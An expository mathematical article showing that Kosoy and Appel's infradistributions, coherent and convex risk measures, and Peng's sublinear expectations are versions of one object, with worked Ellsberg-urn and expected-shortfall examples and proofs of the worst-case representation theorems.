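# Infradistributions, coherent risk measures and sublinear expectations

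## What are risk measures, sublinear expectations and infradistributions?

An infradistribution is a mathematical object used in place of a probability distribution when the odds are only partly known. It gives each payoff a worst-case value instead of the expected value a probability distribution would give. In the simplest case, this is the lowest expected value the payoff has under any probability distribution in a set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the concept in 2020 as the basis of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for learners too small to describe the whole world they act in.

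Infradistributions are almost the same mathematical object as risk measures and sublinear expectations, which are older. Mathematicians in finance developed coherent and convex risk measures to decide how much capital a bank should hold against a position. The probabilist Shige Peng developed sublinear expectations to do probability theory without choosing a single model. They were all dealing with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty that can't be quantified. Because they had different uses in mind, they chose different names and sign conventions, and technical conditions that don't match exactly.

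### Payoffs, worst cases and the Ellsberg urn

X is the set of possible outcomes. A payoff f is a bounded function that gives each outcome a real number, where higher is better. A measure m gives each set of outcomes a nonnegative weight, and the weight of a union of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their weights. A probability distribution is a measure whose total weight is 1. The expectation of f under m, written m(f), is the sum of the payoff's values, each multiplied by the weight of the outcomes that yield it (an integral when X is infinite). A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A functional assigns a single number to a whole payoff. It is concave if its value at any weighted average of two payoffs is at least the same weighted average of its values at those payoffs.

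A standard example illustrates the worst case. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) discusses situations in which many reasonable people depart from Leonard Savage's postulates of rational choice. A person who follows those postulates acts as if maximising expected utility for some probability distribution. In the version on the experimental-economics site EconPort, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player bets on the colour of one ball and wins $100 or nothing, but here the prize is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

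Red has probability 1/3. Let p be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Yellow then has probability 2/3 − p. (An actual urn allows only multiples of 1/90, but including the values in between doesn't change the worst case for any payoff.) The lower expectation h(f) is the smallest expected payoff over all these values of p.

| Bet | Expected payoff | Where the worst case lies | h |
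|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | any p | 1/3 |
| Black | p | p = 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − p | p = 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | any p | 2/3 |

The typical player prefers red to black and also prefers black or yellow to red or yellow. No single value of p fits both preferences, because the first requires p below 1/3 and the second requires p above 1/3. Ellsberg held that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately, but that the behaviour is still deliberate and orderly. Ranking the bets by their worst-case values matches both preferences, since red has 1/3 against 0 for black, and black or yellow has 2/3 against 1/3 for red or yellow.

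Different bets also have different worst cases. A bet on black has its lowest value when the urn has no black balls, and a bet on red or yellow has its lowest value when the urn has no yellow balls. Together the two bets pay 1 for certain, yet their separate worst-case values add up to only 1/3. Under an ordinary expectation the two values would add up to 1, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

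### Risk measures

A regulator who looks at a bank's position wants a number: how much capital must the bank add before the position becomes acceptable? Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, take this as the definition of risk. The position is a payoff f, its discounted net worth at the end of a trading period. Given a set A of acceptable positions, the risk measure is

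ρ(f) = inf{c : f + c ∈ A},

the least amount of cash c that brings the position into A. A negative ρ(f) means that the owner could take money out and still satisfy the regulator.

When Föllmer and Weber wrote their survey, the industry's standard tool was still Value at Risk, which counts a position as acceptable if the probability of a loss stays below a threshold, say 5%. They show with a small example that this can penalize diversification. Suppose two loans default independently, each with probability 4%, and each costs the bank 1 if it does. If the bank holds one whole loan, it loses money with probability 4% and needs no capital. If it holds half of each loan, it loses money with probability 7.84% and must hold 0.5 in capital. Value at Risk also ignores the size of the rare loss, so a single loan that cost 1,000 on default would still need no capital.

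Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, answered with four properties that a reasonable measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Heath, in a talk also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, gave the practical grievances behind the work, in which Heath had been one of the four authors. Value at Risk can discourage diversification, and a firm cannot use it to divide a risk limit among its activities. For all positions f and g, the axioms are:

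- **Monotonicity.** If f ≥ g in every outcome, then ρ(f) ≤ ρ(g). A position that never pays less needs no more capital.
- **Cash-additivity, with a sign change.** ρ(f + c) = ρ(f) − c for every constant c. Each unit of cash in hand lowers the requirement by one unit.
- **Subadditivity.** ρ(f + g) ≤ ρ(f) + ρ(g). Merging two positions creates no extra risk.
- **Positive homogeneity.** ρ(af) = aρ(f) for every a ≥ 0. Doubling a position doubles its requirement.

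Value at Risk satisfies all the coherence axioms except subadditivity. None of the axioms involves probabilities, but one can prove that, under suitable conditions, every coherent risk measure is the worst expected loss over some set of probability distributions.

Positive homogeneity is the axiom that finance found hardest to accept. Under it an acceptable position stays acceptable at any size, and Föllmer and Weber call that questionable from a financial point of view. A regulator might also want to accept a position whenever its expected utility is high enough, and with a strictly concave utility function the resulting measure is not homogeneous. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, therefore extended the concept, as Heath and the pair Marco Frittelli and Emanuela Rosazza Gianin did independently. A convex risk measure keeps monotonicity and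 cash-additivity and replaces the other two axioms with convexity:

ρ(pf + (1 − p)g) ≤ pρ(f) + (1 − p)ρ(g) for every weight p between 0 and 1.

Under a convex risk measure, the risk of a mix of two positions is at most the weighted average of their risks, but doubling a position can more than double its risk. The worst-case formula for a convex measure subtracts a penalty from the expected loss under each distribution, so some distributions can count for more than others. Every coherent measure is convex, and a convex measure is coherent exactly when it is positively homogeneous.

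### Sublinear expectations

Classical limit theorems assume that observations are independent and share one distribution. Peng argues in *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty* (2010) that real data, especially in finance, often violate this assumption. He therefore made expectation, rather than probability, the basic notion of probability theory and let it be nonlinear from the start.

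A sublinear expectation E acts on a linear space of functions that contains the constants and, with each function, its absolute value. It has four properties:

- **Monotonicity.** If f ≥ g, then E[f] ≥ E[g].
- **Constant preservation.** E[c] = c for every constant c.
- **Subadditivity.** E[f + g] ≤ E[f] + E[g].
- **Positive homogeneity.** E[af] = aE[f] for every a ≥ 0.

Constant preservation and subadditivity together imply cash-additivity, E[f + c] = E[f] + c, so Peng does not need to list it. Peng calls a functional with only monotonicity and constant preservation a nonlinear expectation, or a convex expectation if it is also convex.

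Peng's first example is another box of balls. It holds 100 balls, each white, black or yellow. The banker discloses only that there are as many white balls as black ones and that this number is between 20 and 25. Let ξ be 1 for white, −1 for black and 0 for yellow. The mean of ξ is exactly 0 whatever the banker has put in the box, but the player doesn't know its spread. The mean of ξ² is the share of balls that are not yellow, which can be anything from 0.4 to 0.5, and E[ξ²] is the largest of these values, 0.5.

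As the example shows, E is an upper expectation, meaning the largest expected value over the models considered. It suits quantities such as losses, where larger values are worse. Researchers in robust statistics used the term "upper expectation" before Peng, and those who study imprecise probabilities call it an upper prevision.

Peng points out that recording only an upper probability for each event generally loses information. Two different nonlinear expectations can match on every bet that pays 1 or 0 but differ on payoffs with more than two levels. This is a good reason to compare the three theories through their functionals rather than through the probabilities of events.

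### Infradistributions

Kosoy and Appel started from a problem in learning theory. A Bayesian learner begins with a set of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of its environment, and updates its confidence in them as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true. This assumption can hardly hold for a learner that is part of the world it is learning about, because that world contains the learner, and perhaps other agents at least as complex, so describing it exactly would take more computation than the learner has. The problem came out of Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment, according to Brittany Gelb's introduction *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

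Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis be partial. Suppose every second bit in a stream is 0 and the rest follow no pattern that the learner could compute. "Every second bit is 0" is true and useful, but no single distribution can express it without adding guesses about the other bits. The set of all distributions that satisfy it expresses it without those guesses. If the learner picks the course of action with the highest worst-case expected payoff over the set, and the true distribution belongs to the set, its expected payoff is at least that worst-case value. The learner can still spread ordinary prior probabilities over several such hypotheses, so it assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open.

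Sets of probability distributions would be enough for a learner that never received evidence. To handle updating, Kosoy and Appel attached two numbers to each distribution μ, a total mass λ, which need not be 1, and an offset b ≥ 0. The result is called an a-measure and is written as a pair (m, b), where m = λμ is a nonnegative measure. It assigns a payoff f the value m(f) + b, so the offset is a guaranteed payoff on top of the expected one. For example, if λ = 1/2 and b = 1/4, the value of the bet on red in the Ellsberg urn is (1/2)(1/3) + 1/4 = 5/12, whichever distribution for the urn the a-measure is built on.

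The original definition covered only payoffs between 0 and 1 on a compact space. (A compact space is one where every sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space.) Kosoy and Appel later widened it to all bounded continuous payoffs on a Polish space. That means a space with a countable dense subset and some notion of distance under which no limits are missing. Finite sets, the natural numbers and the real line all qualify. In this later version, an infradistribution in set form is a set H of a-measures with these properties:

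- **Convexity.** H contains the weighted averages of its members.
- **Closure.** H contains its limit points.
- **Upper completeness.** If (m, b) is in H, so is (m, b + c) for every c ≥ 0.
- **Projected compactness.** The measures m that occur in H all lie within one compact set of measures.
- **Normalisation.** Some member has b = 0, some member has λ + b = 1, and every member has λ + b ≥ 1.

Upper completeness requires the set to include all larger offsets. These never affect the minimum, because a larger offset only raises a value. Including them means that two sets that give every payoff the same worst-case value are the same set. Normalisation fixes the scale by giving the constant payoff 0 a worst-case value of 0 and the constant payoff 1 a worst-case value of 1.

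The functional form describes the same object by its values. It is a functional h on the bounded continuous payoffs with five properties:

- **Monotonicity.** If f ≥ g, then h(f) ≥ h(g).
- **Concavity.** h(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ ph(f) + (1 − p)h(g) for every p between 0 and 1.
- **Normalisation.** h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.
- **Lipschitz continuity.** For some constant L, the values h(f) and h(g) never differ by more than L times the largest gap between f and g.
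- **Compact almost-support.** For every ε > 0 there is a compact set C of outcomes such that, whenever f and g agree on C, h(f) and h(g) differ by at most ε times the largest gap between f and g.

The last condition generalises the fact that a single distribution on the real line must put little probability far from the origin. It holds automatically for the urn because there are only three outcomes.

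Kosoy and Appel proved that the set H and the functional h determine each other. The value h(f) is the infimum of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in H, and H consists of every a-measure (m, b) such that m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff f.

Two kinds of infradistribution matter most for the comparison with finance. Both are defined by the minimal points of H, which are the a-measures whose offset cannot be lowered without leaving the set. An infradistribution is cash-additive (C-additive in infra-Bayesian texts) if all its minimal points have λ = 1, or equivalently if h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every constant c. It is crisp if all its minimal points also have b = 0, and then h(af + c) = ah(f) + c for every a ≥ 0. A crisp infradistribution amounts to a closed convex set of probability distributions. The urn gives a crisp infradistribution whose minimal points are the distributions with p between 0 and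 2/3.

A small change to the urn example gives an infradistribution that is cash-additive but not crisp. Suppose the set contains only the distribution with p = 1/3 at offset 0, the one with p = 0 at offset 0.1, and the a-measures needed to complete the set. The bet on black then has the value 0.1, the smaller of 1/3 and 0.1. Doubling the prize leaves the value at 0.1, the smaller of 2/3 and 0.1, so the infradistribution is not crisp. It is cash-additive because adding a sure amount to the payoff adds exactly that amount to the value.

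### Converting between the three

A risk measure counts the capital a position lacks, Peng's expectation takes the upper end of a range, and an infradistribution takes the lower end. One line converts them, on payoffs where all three make sense:

h(f) = −ρ(f) = −E[−f].

Peng gives the part of this correspondence that links finance to sublinear expectations, ρ(f) = E[−f]. The lower expectation is h(f) = −ρ(f), and the minus sign reverses the inequalities. Subadditivity, ρ(f + g) ≤ ρ(f) + ρ(g), becomes superadditivity, h(f + g) ≥ h(f) + h(g), and a convex ρ gives a concave h. For a constant c, cash-additivity changes from ρ(f + c) = ρ(f) − c to h(f + c) = h(f) + c.

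The bet f on red or yellow has h(f) = 1/3. As a risk measure, ρ(f) = −1/3, so the holder could withdraw 1/3 and the position would remain acceptable. In Peng's terms, −f is a loss of 1 on red or yellow, and its expected value runs from −1 to −1/3 as the urn's composition varies. The largest of these values is E[−f] = −1/3, and changing its sign gives 1/3 again. Applying E to the bet itself gives E[f] = 1, the expected value in an urn with no black balls. The player's information only places the bet's expected value between 1/3 and 1.

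The table shows which names correspond, for risk measures with ρ(0) = 0. The following sections justify these correspondences and derive the extra conditions they need when X is infinite.

| Infradistribution | Minimal points | Risk measure | Peng's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | Coherent | Sublinear expectation |
| Cash-additive | λ = 1, any b ≥ 0 | Convex | Convex expectation |

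## Why is a coherent risk measure a worst case over probability distributions?

One theorem represents coherent risk measures, sublinear expectations and crisp infradistributions as worst cases over sets of probability distributions, which is why the three correspond to one another. Here is the theorem for a finite set X of outcomes, in Peng's notation.

**Representation theorem.** A functional E on the payoffs is a sublinear expectation exactly when some nonempty set C of probability distributions satisfies E[f] = sup{μ(f) : μ ∈ C} for every payoff f.

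(The supremum, sup, is the least upper bound, and it is a maximum if C is closed.) The set C also gives the other two functionals. The risk measure ρ(f) = E[−f] is the largest expected loss over C, and the lower expectation h(f) = −E[−f] is the smallest expected payoff over C.

It is easy to check that the supremum of expectations over a set C of distributions satisfies the axioms. Every ordinary expectation is monotone, preserves constants and scales with the payoff, and the supremum keeps all three properties. For subadditivity, every μ in C satisfies μ(f + g) = μ(f) + μ(g) ≤ E[f] + E[g], so the supremum E[f + g] is also at most E[f] + E[g]. The inequality is strict when no single distribution gives both payoffs their largest expected value, as with the bets on black and on red or yellow in the Ellsberg urn.

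### Building the distributions from the axioms

The other direction is harder because the axioms contain no distributions. Peng builds the distributions as linear functionals. A functional ℓ is linear if ℓ(af + bg) = aℓ(f) + bℓ(g) for all payoffs f and g and all numbers a and b. It is dominated if ℓ(g) ≤ E[g] for every payoff g. To show that E is the maximum of the dominated linear functionals, it is enough to find, for each payoff f, one with ℓ(f) = E[f].

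Fix a payoff f. Its multiples af, for all real a, form a line through the zero payoff. On this line, set

ℓ(af) = aE[f],

which gives ℓ(f) = E[f]. The bound holds all along the line. For a ≥ 0, positive homogeneity turns it into an equality. For a = −1, subadditivity gives 0 = E[f − f] ≤ E[f] + E[−f], so ℓ(−f) = −E[f] ≤ E[−f]. Positive homogeneity carries this over to every other negative a.

The Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result of functional analysis, now extends ℓ from the line to all payoffs and preserves both linearity and the bound. One can see why it works by adding one payoff at a time. Take a payoff g that is not on the line and choose a value v for ℓ(g). By linearity, this choice settles ℓ on every combination of f and g. The bound requires that, for all payoffs u and w on the line,

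ℓ(w) − E[w − g] ≤ v ≤ E[u + g] − ℓ(u).

There is room for v if no left-hand side exceeds any right-hand side. None does, because

ℓ(u) + ℓ(w) = ℓ(u + w) ≤ E[u + w] ≤ E[u + g] + E[w − g].

The last step uses subadditivity again, since u + w is the sum of u + g and w − g. Positive homogeneity then extends the argument to the other multiples of g. If X has n outcomes, at most n such extensions are enough to cover every payoff. If X is infinite, the general proof uses a form of the axiom of choice to continue past every finite stage.

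So far the proof has used only subadditivity and positive homogeneity. The functional ℓ is linear, but it might still give some outcome a negative weight, or its weights might not add up to 1. The remaining two axioms rule this out. If g ≥ 0, then −g ≤ 0, and monotonicity gives E[−g] ≤ 0. Therefore

ℓ(g) = −ℓ(−g) ≥ −E[−g] ≥ 0.

For a constant c, the bound gives ℓ(c) ≤ E[c] = c and −ℓ(c) = ℓ(−c) ≤ E[−c] = −c, so ℓ(c) = c. Let the weight of each outcome be the value of ℓ at the bet that pays 1 on that outcome and 0 otherwise. The weights are nonnegative and add up to ℓ(1) = 1, so they form a probability distribution μ, with μ(g) = ℓ(g) for every payoff g. This completes the proof. On an infinite X, the argument only guarantees weights that add up over finitely many events at a time, and getting an ordinary distribution requires a further continuity condition.

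In the urn example, the number of possible extensions depends on f. Let f be the bet on black, so E[f] = 2/3. The bet on red has expected value 1/3 in every urn, so the bound forces ℓ to give it 1/3. The bets on the three colours add up to a sure payment of 1, so ℓ gives the bet on yellow 0. The only possible extension is therefore the expectation for the urn with 60 black balls and no yellow ones. If f is the bet on red instead, every composition of the urn gives f the expected value E[f] = 1/3, so each one provides an extension. Hahn–Banach guarantees only that at least one exists.

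### The set as a shape

The probability distributions over three outcomes form a triangle. At each corner, one outcome has probability 1. The distributions for the Ellsberg urn all assign probability 1/3 to red, so they form a segment parallel to the side between the black and yellow corners.

A payoff f divides the triangle into parallel lines, and the expected value of f is constant along each line. As we slide a line across the triangle towards lower values, the value on the last line that touches the set C is the worst case, h(f). With more outcomes, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional simplex and the lines become hyperplanes, but the procedure is the same.

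Each payoff f therefore restricts the distributions μ to the half-space where μ(f) ≥ h(f). The distributions that meet all these constraints form a closed convex set. This is the set of dominated functionals from the proof, and the largest set that represents h.

Smaller sets can also represent h. In the urn, the two distributions with p = 0 and p = 2/3 already give every payoff its worst-case value, because the expected payoff is linear in p and so is lowest at one of these endpoints. Adding averages of the two distributions doesn't lower the worst-case value of any payoff, and neither does adding a set's limit points.

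Among closed convex sets, however, the choice is unique. Suppose C and D are closed and convex, and some distribution ν is in D but not in C. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a payoff f whose expected value under ν is lower than its worst case over C. Since ν is in D, the worst case of f over D is also lower than its worst case over C, so the two sets have different lower expectations. For example, let ν give red probability 1/2 and the other two colours 1/4 each. The bet on black or yellow has expected value 1/2 under ν and 2/3 under every distribution in the urn's set, so it separates ν from that set.

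Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, recover the same set from the positions that a regulator accepts. A distribution belongs to the set exactly when no acceptable position has a positive expected loss under it. In the urn example, buying the bet on black or yellow for 2/3 is acceptable but has an expected loss of 1/6 under ν, so ν is not in the set. Allowing expected losses up to some finite limit would not admit ν or any other excluded distribution, because positive homogeneity makes any number of copies of an acceptable position acceptable, and the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of copies.

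### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall at level λ is the average loss over the worst fraction λ of cases. Föllmer and Knispel call it Average Value at Risk. If a position has four equally likely payoffs, −100, 0, 20 and 40, then the worst half of cases are −100 and 0. Their mean is −50, so the expected shortfall at level 1/2 is 50.

The same number is a worst case, the lowest expected payoff over a set of distributions. Take the uniform distribution as the reference measure, so that each outcome has reference probability 1/4. The density of another distribution μ at an outcome is its probability there divided by 1/4. Let C be the set of all distributions whose density is at most 2, so that no outcome has a probability above 1/2. The expected payoff is lowest when −100 has probability 1/2, the most allowed, and 0 has the other 1/2, which again gives −50.

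At a general level λ, the cap on the density is 1/λ. Moving probability from a better outcome to a worse one lowers the expected payoff, so the worst distribution starts from the lowest payoff and gives each outcome as much probability as the cap allows, until the total reaches 1. At that point it has covered the worst share λ of cases. If the boundary of that share falls inside an outcome, only part of that outcome counts, as at level 2/5 in the table.

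| Level λ | Highest density | Worst probabilities for −100, 0, 20, 40 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −100 |
| 2/5 | 2.5 | 0.625, 0.375, 0, 0 | −62.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | −50 |
| 3/4 | 4/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | −26.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | −10 |

At level 1 the set contains only the reference measure, and the value is the ordinary mean. At level 1/4 the set contains every distribution on the four outcomes, and the value is the lowest payoff. These distributions form a tetrahedron. At level 1/2 the cap cuts off the tetrahedron's four corners, leaving an octahedron. Each of the octahedron's six vertices gives probability 1/2 to each of two outcomes, so the value is the lowest of six average payoffs, one for each pair of outcomes.

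Expected shortfall is a worst case over a fixed set of probability distributions, so it is coherent by the easy half of the theorem and we don't need to check each axiom. It depends only on how likely each payoff is under the reference measure. Föllmer and Knispel describe the general structure of convex risk measures with this property using mixtures of expected shortfalls at different levels.

### Why Value at Risk has no such set

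Value at Risk can penalize diversification even more severely than in the example of the two loans. The four outcomes are still equally likely, and the threshold for the probability of a loss is 25%. Each of four positions loses 100 in a different outcome and pays 0 in the other three. Each position loses money with probability 25%, which the threshold allows, so it needs no capital. Any two of them together lose 100 with probability 50%, so the pair needs capital of 100. Subadditivity would require the capital for the pair to be at most the sum of the capital for each position, which is 0.

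The four positions together lose 100 in every outcome, but a regulator who relied on Value at Risk would have accepted each one without requiring capital.

The failure also follows from the theorem. Suppose Value at Risk were the worst expected loss over some set C of probability distributions. Since the first position needs no capital, every distribution in C would have to give the first outcome probability 0. The same goes for the other three outcomes. No probability distribution gives all four outcomes probability 0, so C would be empty.

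Expected shortfall at level 1/4 avoids the problem by requiring 100 for each position. At level 1/2 it requires 50 for each position, 100 for any pair, and 100 for all four together, which is half the 200 they need separately.

In Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities, a person's prices "avoid sure loss" if no combination of trades at those prices is certain to lose money. Pelessoni and Vicig (2001), in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions*, proved that Value at Risk need not satisfy this condition, which is weaker than coherence. The regulator, who may share the liability if a firm becomes insolvent, would bear the loss. Pelessoni and Vicig add that a regulator and an insurer usually cooperate to avoid a sure loss, whereas a bookmaker would happily inflict one on a customer.

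The failure depends on the threshold. If the threshold is below 25% in the example, each position needs capital of 100 and the sure loss goes away. Pelessoni and Vicig found that, in a fairly general case, Value at Risk tends to avoid sure loss when the assessment is cautious enough.

A risk measure that avoids sure loss but isn't coherent can be made coherent by a standard method that Walley calls natural extension. The method uses all the distributions under which no position's expected loss exceeds the capital the original measure assigns to that position. Such a distribution exists if and only if the original measure avoids sure loss. The worst expected loss over these distributions is a coherent risk measure, and it is never larger than the original.

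### The crisp case of infra-Bayesian duality

Kosoy and Appel's duality between sets of a-measures and functionals reduces to the representation theorem when the infradistribution is crisp. Let h be the functional form of a crisp infradistribution and define E[f] = −h(−f). Monotonicity, constant preservation and positive homogeneity carry over from h to E at once. Subadditivity takes one line. By homogeneity and then concavity,

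h(f + g) = 2h(f/2 + g/2) ≥ h(f) + h(g),

and the change of sign reverses the inequality. So E is a sublinear expectation, and the theorem makes h(f) the smallest value of μ(f) over a set of distributions.

The duality leads to the same set. It assigns to h the set H of all a-measures (m, b) such that m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff f. Since this has to hold for every multiple af as well, divide the inequality for af by a and use homogeneity:

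m(f) + b/a ≥ h(f) for every a > 0.

As a grows, b/a shrinks to 0, which leaves m(f) ≥ h(f). This condition doesn't involve the offset b, so any b ≥ 0 works. Setting f to the constant payoffs 1 and −1 gives λ ≥ 1 and −λ ≥ −1, so the total mass λ is 1 and m is a probability distribution μ. So H is the set of all pairs (μ, b) with b ≥ 0 and μ(f) ≥ h(f) for every f. Replacing f with −f turns the last condition into μ(f) ≤ E[f], which is Peng's condition for a dominated functional.

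In the urn, the minimal points of H form the segment in the triangle.

The proofs are also similar. Kosoy and Appel use the Legendre–Fenchel transform, which describes a convex function by the linear functions that lie below it. Föllmer and Knispel use the same transform to explain the worst-case formula for risk measures. Peng's argument for the coherent case is more elementary and uses the Hahn–Banach theorem.

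### A theorem found several times

The earliest version that Peng knows of comes from robust statistics, which studies methods that still work when the data depart from the assumed model. In a 1981 book, Peter Huber defined "upper expectations" by the axioms that finance later called coherence. According to Föllmer and Knispel, Huber also gave the worst-case formula but proved it only for a finite set of outcomes.

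The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler reached the formula in 1989 by starting from a person's preferences instead of a functional and weakening Savage's axioms of rational choice. Föllmer and Knispel give the result in the language of risk measures. The person ranks each payoff f by the lowest value of μ(u(f)) over a set of distributions μ, where u is a utility function. This value is a crisp lower expectation of the utility of f, and of f itself only when u is linear. With this ranking, the typical choices in Ellsberg's urn also follow from axioms about preference.

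In a 1991 book, Walley defined the lower prevision of a payoff as the highest price a person would pay for it, and the upper prevision as the lowest price at which the person would sell it. These prices are coherent if they avoid sure loss and no combination of the person's other commitments implies a better price for any payoff. Walley's upper envelope theorem, the representation theorem for such prices, shows that a coherent upper prevision is the largest expected value over the precise previsions it dominates, and that one of them always attains this value.

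On a linear space of payoffs, coherence comes down to three axioms for an upper prevision P: positive homogeneity, subadditivity and P(f) ≤ sup f. The last one replaces both monotonicity and constant preservation. If f ≤ g, then

P(f) ≤ P(f − g) + P(g) ≤ sup(f − g) + P(g) ≤ P(g),

which is monotonicity. For a constant c, the axiom gives P(c) ≤ c and P(−c) ≤ −c. Subadditivity gives P(c) ≥ −P(−c) ≥ c, so P(c) = c. Walley's upper previsions on a linear space are thus Peng's sublinear expectations under another name.

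Artzner and colleagues proved the theorem for finitely many outcomes in 1999, as a result about capital requirements. They presented it as showing that every coherent risk measure is scenario-based, meaning that it takes the largest expected loss over a set of scenarios. Peng describes their result as an independent rediscovery. *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2002) extended the definition beyond finite sets of outcomes.

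Pelessoni and Vicig connected the financial version with Walley's. They interpreted ρ(f) as the least amount a person would ask for to take on the position f. Taking on f for a fee is the same as selling −f at that price, so ρ(f) is the upper prevision of −f, after discounting to present value. They proved that on a linear space, the risk measures defined this way are exactly the coherent risk measures of Artzner and colleagues.

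The connection also gave finance Walley's definition of coherence, which works on any collection of payoffs, even one that doesn't contain the sums of its members. A regulator who has to assess ten positions can therefore build a coherent measure from scenarios that each specify only ten expected values, not a full probability distribution. The measure can always be extended coherently to positions added later.

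Peng knew of the financial work when he developed his theory. Guo, Pan and Peng (2018), in *Martingale Problem under Nonlinear Expectations*, name risk measures as one of the theory's motivations.

When Kosoy and Appel first set out the mathematics of infradistributions, they wrote that they had learned of imprecise probability and Peng's book only after working out the same ideas themselves. They described their first three theorems as fairly elementary and probably already proved in more general form in convex analysis. One of these, which they call the full characterisation, is the counterpart of the uniqueness argument above and establishes that if two closed convex sets have different minimal points, some payoff has different worst-case values over them.

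They later wrote, more specifically, that crisp infradistributions correspond to Peng's functionals and to Walley's lower previsions, and the derivation above confirms this. But they claimed two innovations they had not found elsewhere. One was attaching the total mass and the offset to each distribution to get a dynamically consistent update rule, under which plans made before the evidence arrives still look best afterwards. The other was the link to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting in an environment.

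## What changes when each distribution carries a penalty?

Kosoy and Appel attached two numbers to each distribution. One of them, the offset, was already used in finance as the penalty in the worst-case formula for convex risk measures. Föllmer and Schied published that formula in 2002, and they arrived at it by dropping the requirement of positive homogeneity.

Positive homogeneity, they objected, ignores liquidity risk: the owner of a very large position may not be able to sell it without driving the price down. Convexity, the axiom they kept, still gives half of homogeneity when ρ(0) = 0. For a ≥ 1, the position f is a mix of af, with weight 1/a, and the zero position, so ρ(f) ≤ ρ(af)/a, or

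ρ(af) ≥ aρ(f).

The capital requirement can grow faster than the position but not more slowly.

A defender of coherence could reply that f should already be net of the cost of selling. Doubling the portfolio would then give a payoff below 2f, so homogeneity, which relates the risk of 2f to that of f, would not apply. Convex risk measures account for the effect of size in the measure instead of the payoff.

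### The worst-case formula with a penalty

For a finite set X of outcomes and the lower expectation h = −ρ, the theorem is as follows.

**Representation theorem.** A real-valued functional h on the payoffs is monotone, concave and cash-additive if and only if there is a function α, assigning each probability distribution μ a real number or +∞, such that h(f) = inf over μ of [μ(f) + α(μ)] for every payoff f.

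Heath stated this finite version independently. *Characterization of the minimal penalty of a convex risk measure* (2012) credits Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin with the representation alongside Föllmer and Schied. In *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice*, Föllmer, Schied and Weber (2007) explain the penalty as a measure of how seriously the agent takes each model. A distribution with penalty 0 counts in full, and one with an infinite penalty is ignored. A distribution with a finite positive penalty determines the value only if its expected payoff is low enough to offset the penalty.

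One direction of the proof is short. For a fixed μ, the expression μ(f) + α(μ) is monotone, concave and cash-additive in f, and the infimum keeps all three properties. It isn't homogeneous, because α(μ) stays the same when f doubles.

For the other direction we have to find the penalty. If the formula holds, then h(f) ≤ μ(f) + α(μ) for every f, so α(μ) can't be smaller than h(f) − μ(f) for any f. The smallest possible penalty is therefore

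α(μ) = sup over f of [h(f) − μ(f)].

Up to signs, this α is the Legendre–Fenchel transform, or convex conjugate, of h. With this α, the penalised value of f is at least h(f) under every distribution. We still need to find, for each f, a distribution under which the penalised value equals h(f).

Since h is concave and X is finite, the graph of h has a tangent plane at f that lies on or above the graph everywhere. In symbols, there is a linear functional ℓ such that, for every payoff g,

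h(g) ≤ h(f) + ℓ(g − f).

Take g = f + u with u ≥ 0. Monotonicity gives h(f + u) ≥ h(f), so ℓ(u) ≥ 0. Now take g = f + 1 and then g = f − 1. Cash-additivity gives ℓ(1) ≥ 1 and ℓ(1) ≤ 1. So ℓ is the expectation under some probability distribution μ, and the inequality becomes

h(g) − μ(g) ≤ h(f) − μ(f) for every g.

The supremum that defines α(μ) is therefore reached at f, so h(f) = μ(f) + α(μ). Setting g = 0 shows that the penalty is also the height of the tangent plane above the zero payoff. If h is positively homogeneous, every tangent plane passes through the origin, so this height is always 0.

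Föllmer and Schied's own proof separates an unacceptable position from the set of acceptable ones, which gives the penalty a financial meaning. The position f − h(f) has value 0, so it is just acceptable, and its expected loss under μ is h(f) − μ(f). The smallest penalty α(μ) is therefore the largest expected loss under μ of any acceptable position. For a coherent measure, this loss is always 0 or infinite, because any number of copies of an acceptable position is acceptable. Under a convex measure, ten copies of an acceptable position may be unacceptable, so the largest expected loss can be positive and finite.

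### The penalty is the offset

In Kosoy and Appel's duality, (m, b) belongs to H when m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff f. For a fixed m, this is a condition on the offset alone:

b ≥ sup over f of [h(f) − m(f)].

The right-hand side is the formula for the smallest penalty, except that m need not have total mass 1. Cash-additivity removes this difference. Together with h(0) = 0 it gives h(c) = c for every constant c, so the supremum is at least c − λc = (1 − λ)c. If λ is not 1, this grows without limit as c goes to plus or minus infinity, and no offset is large enough. Every member of H therefore has λ = 1, and

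H = {(μ, b) : b ≥ α(μ)}.

The minimal points are the pairs (μ, α(μ)) with a finite penalty. Conversely, if all minimal points have λ = 1, adding c to a payoff adds c to each μ(f) + b and therefore to the infimum. This proves the equivalence that Kosoy and Appel use to define cash-additivity.

They also show that it is enough that h(c) = c for every constant c, and the argument above used nothing more. Peng's convex expectations are therefore cash-additive too.

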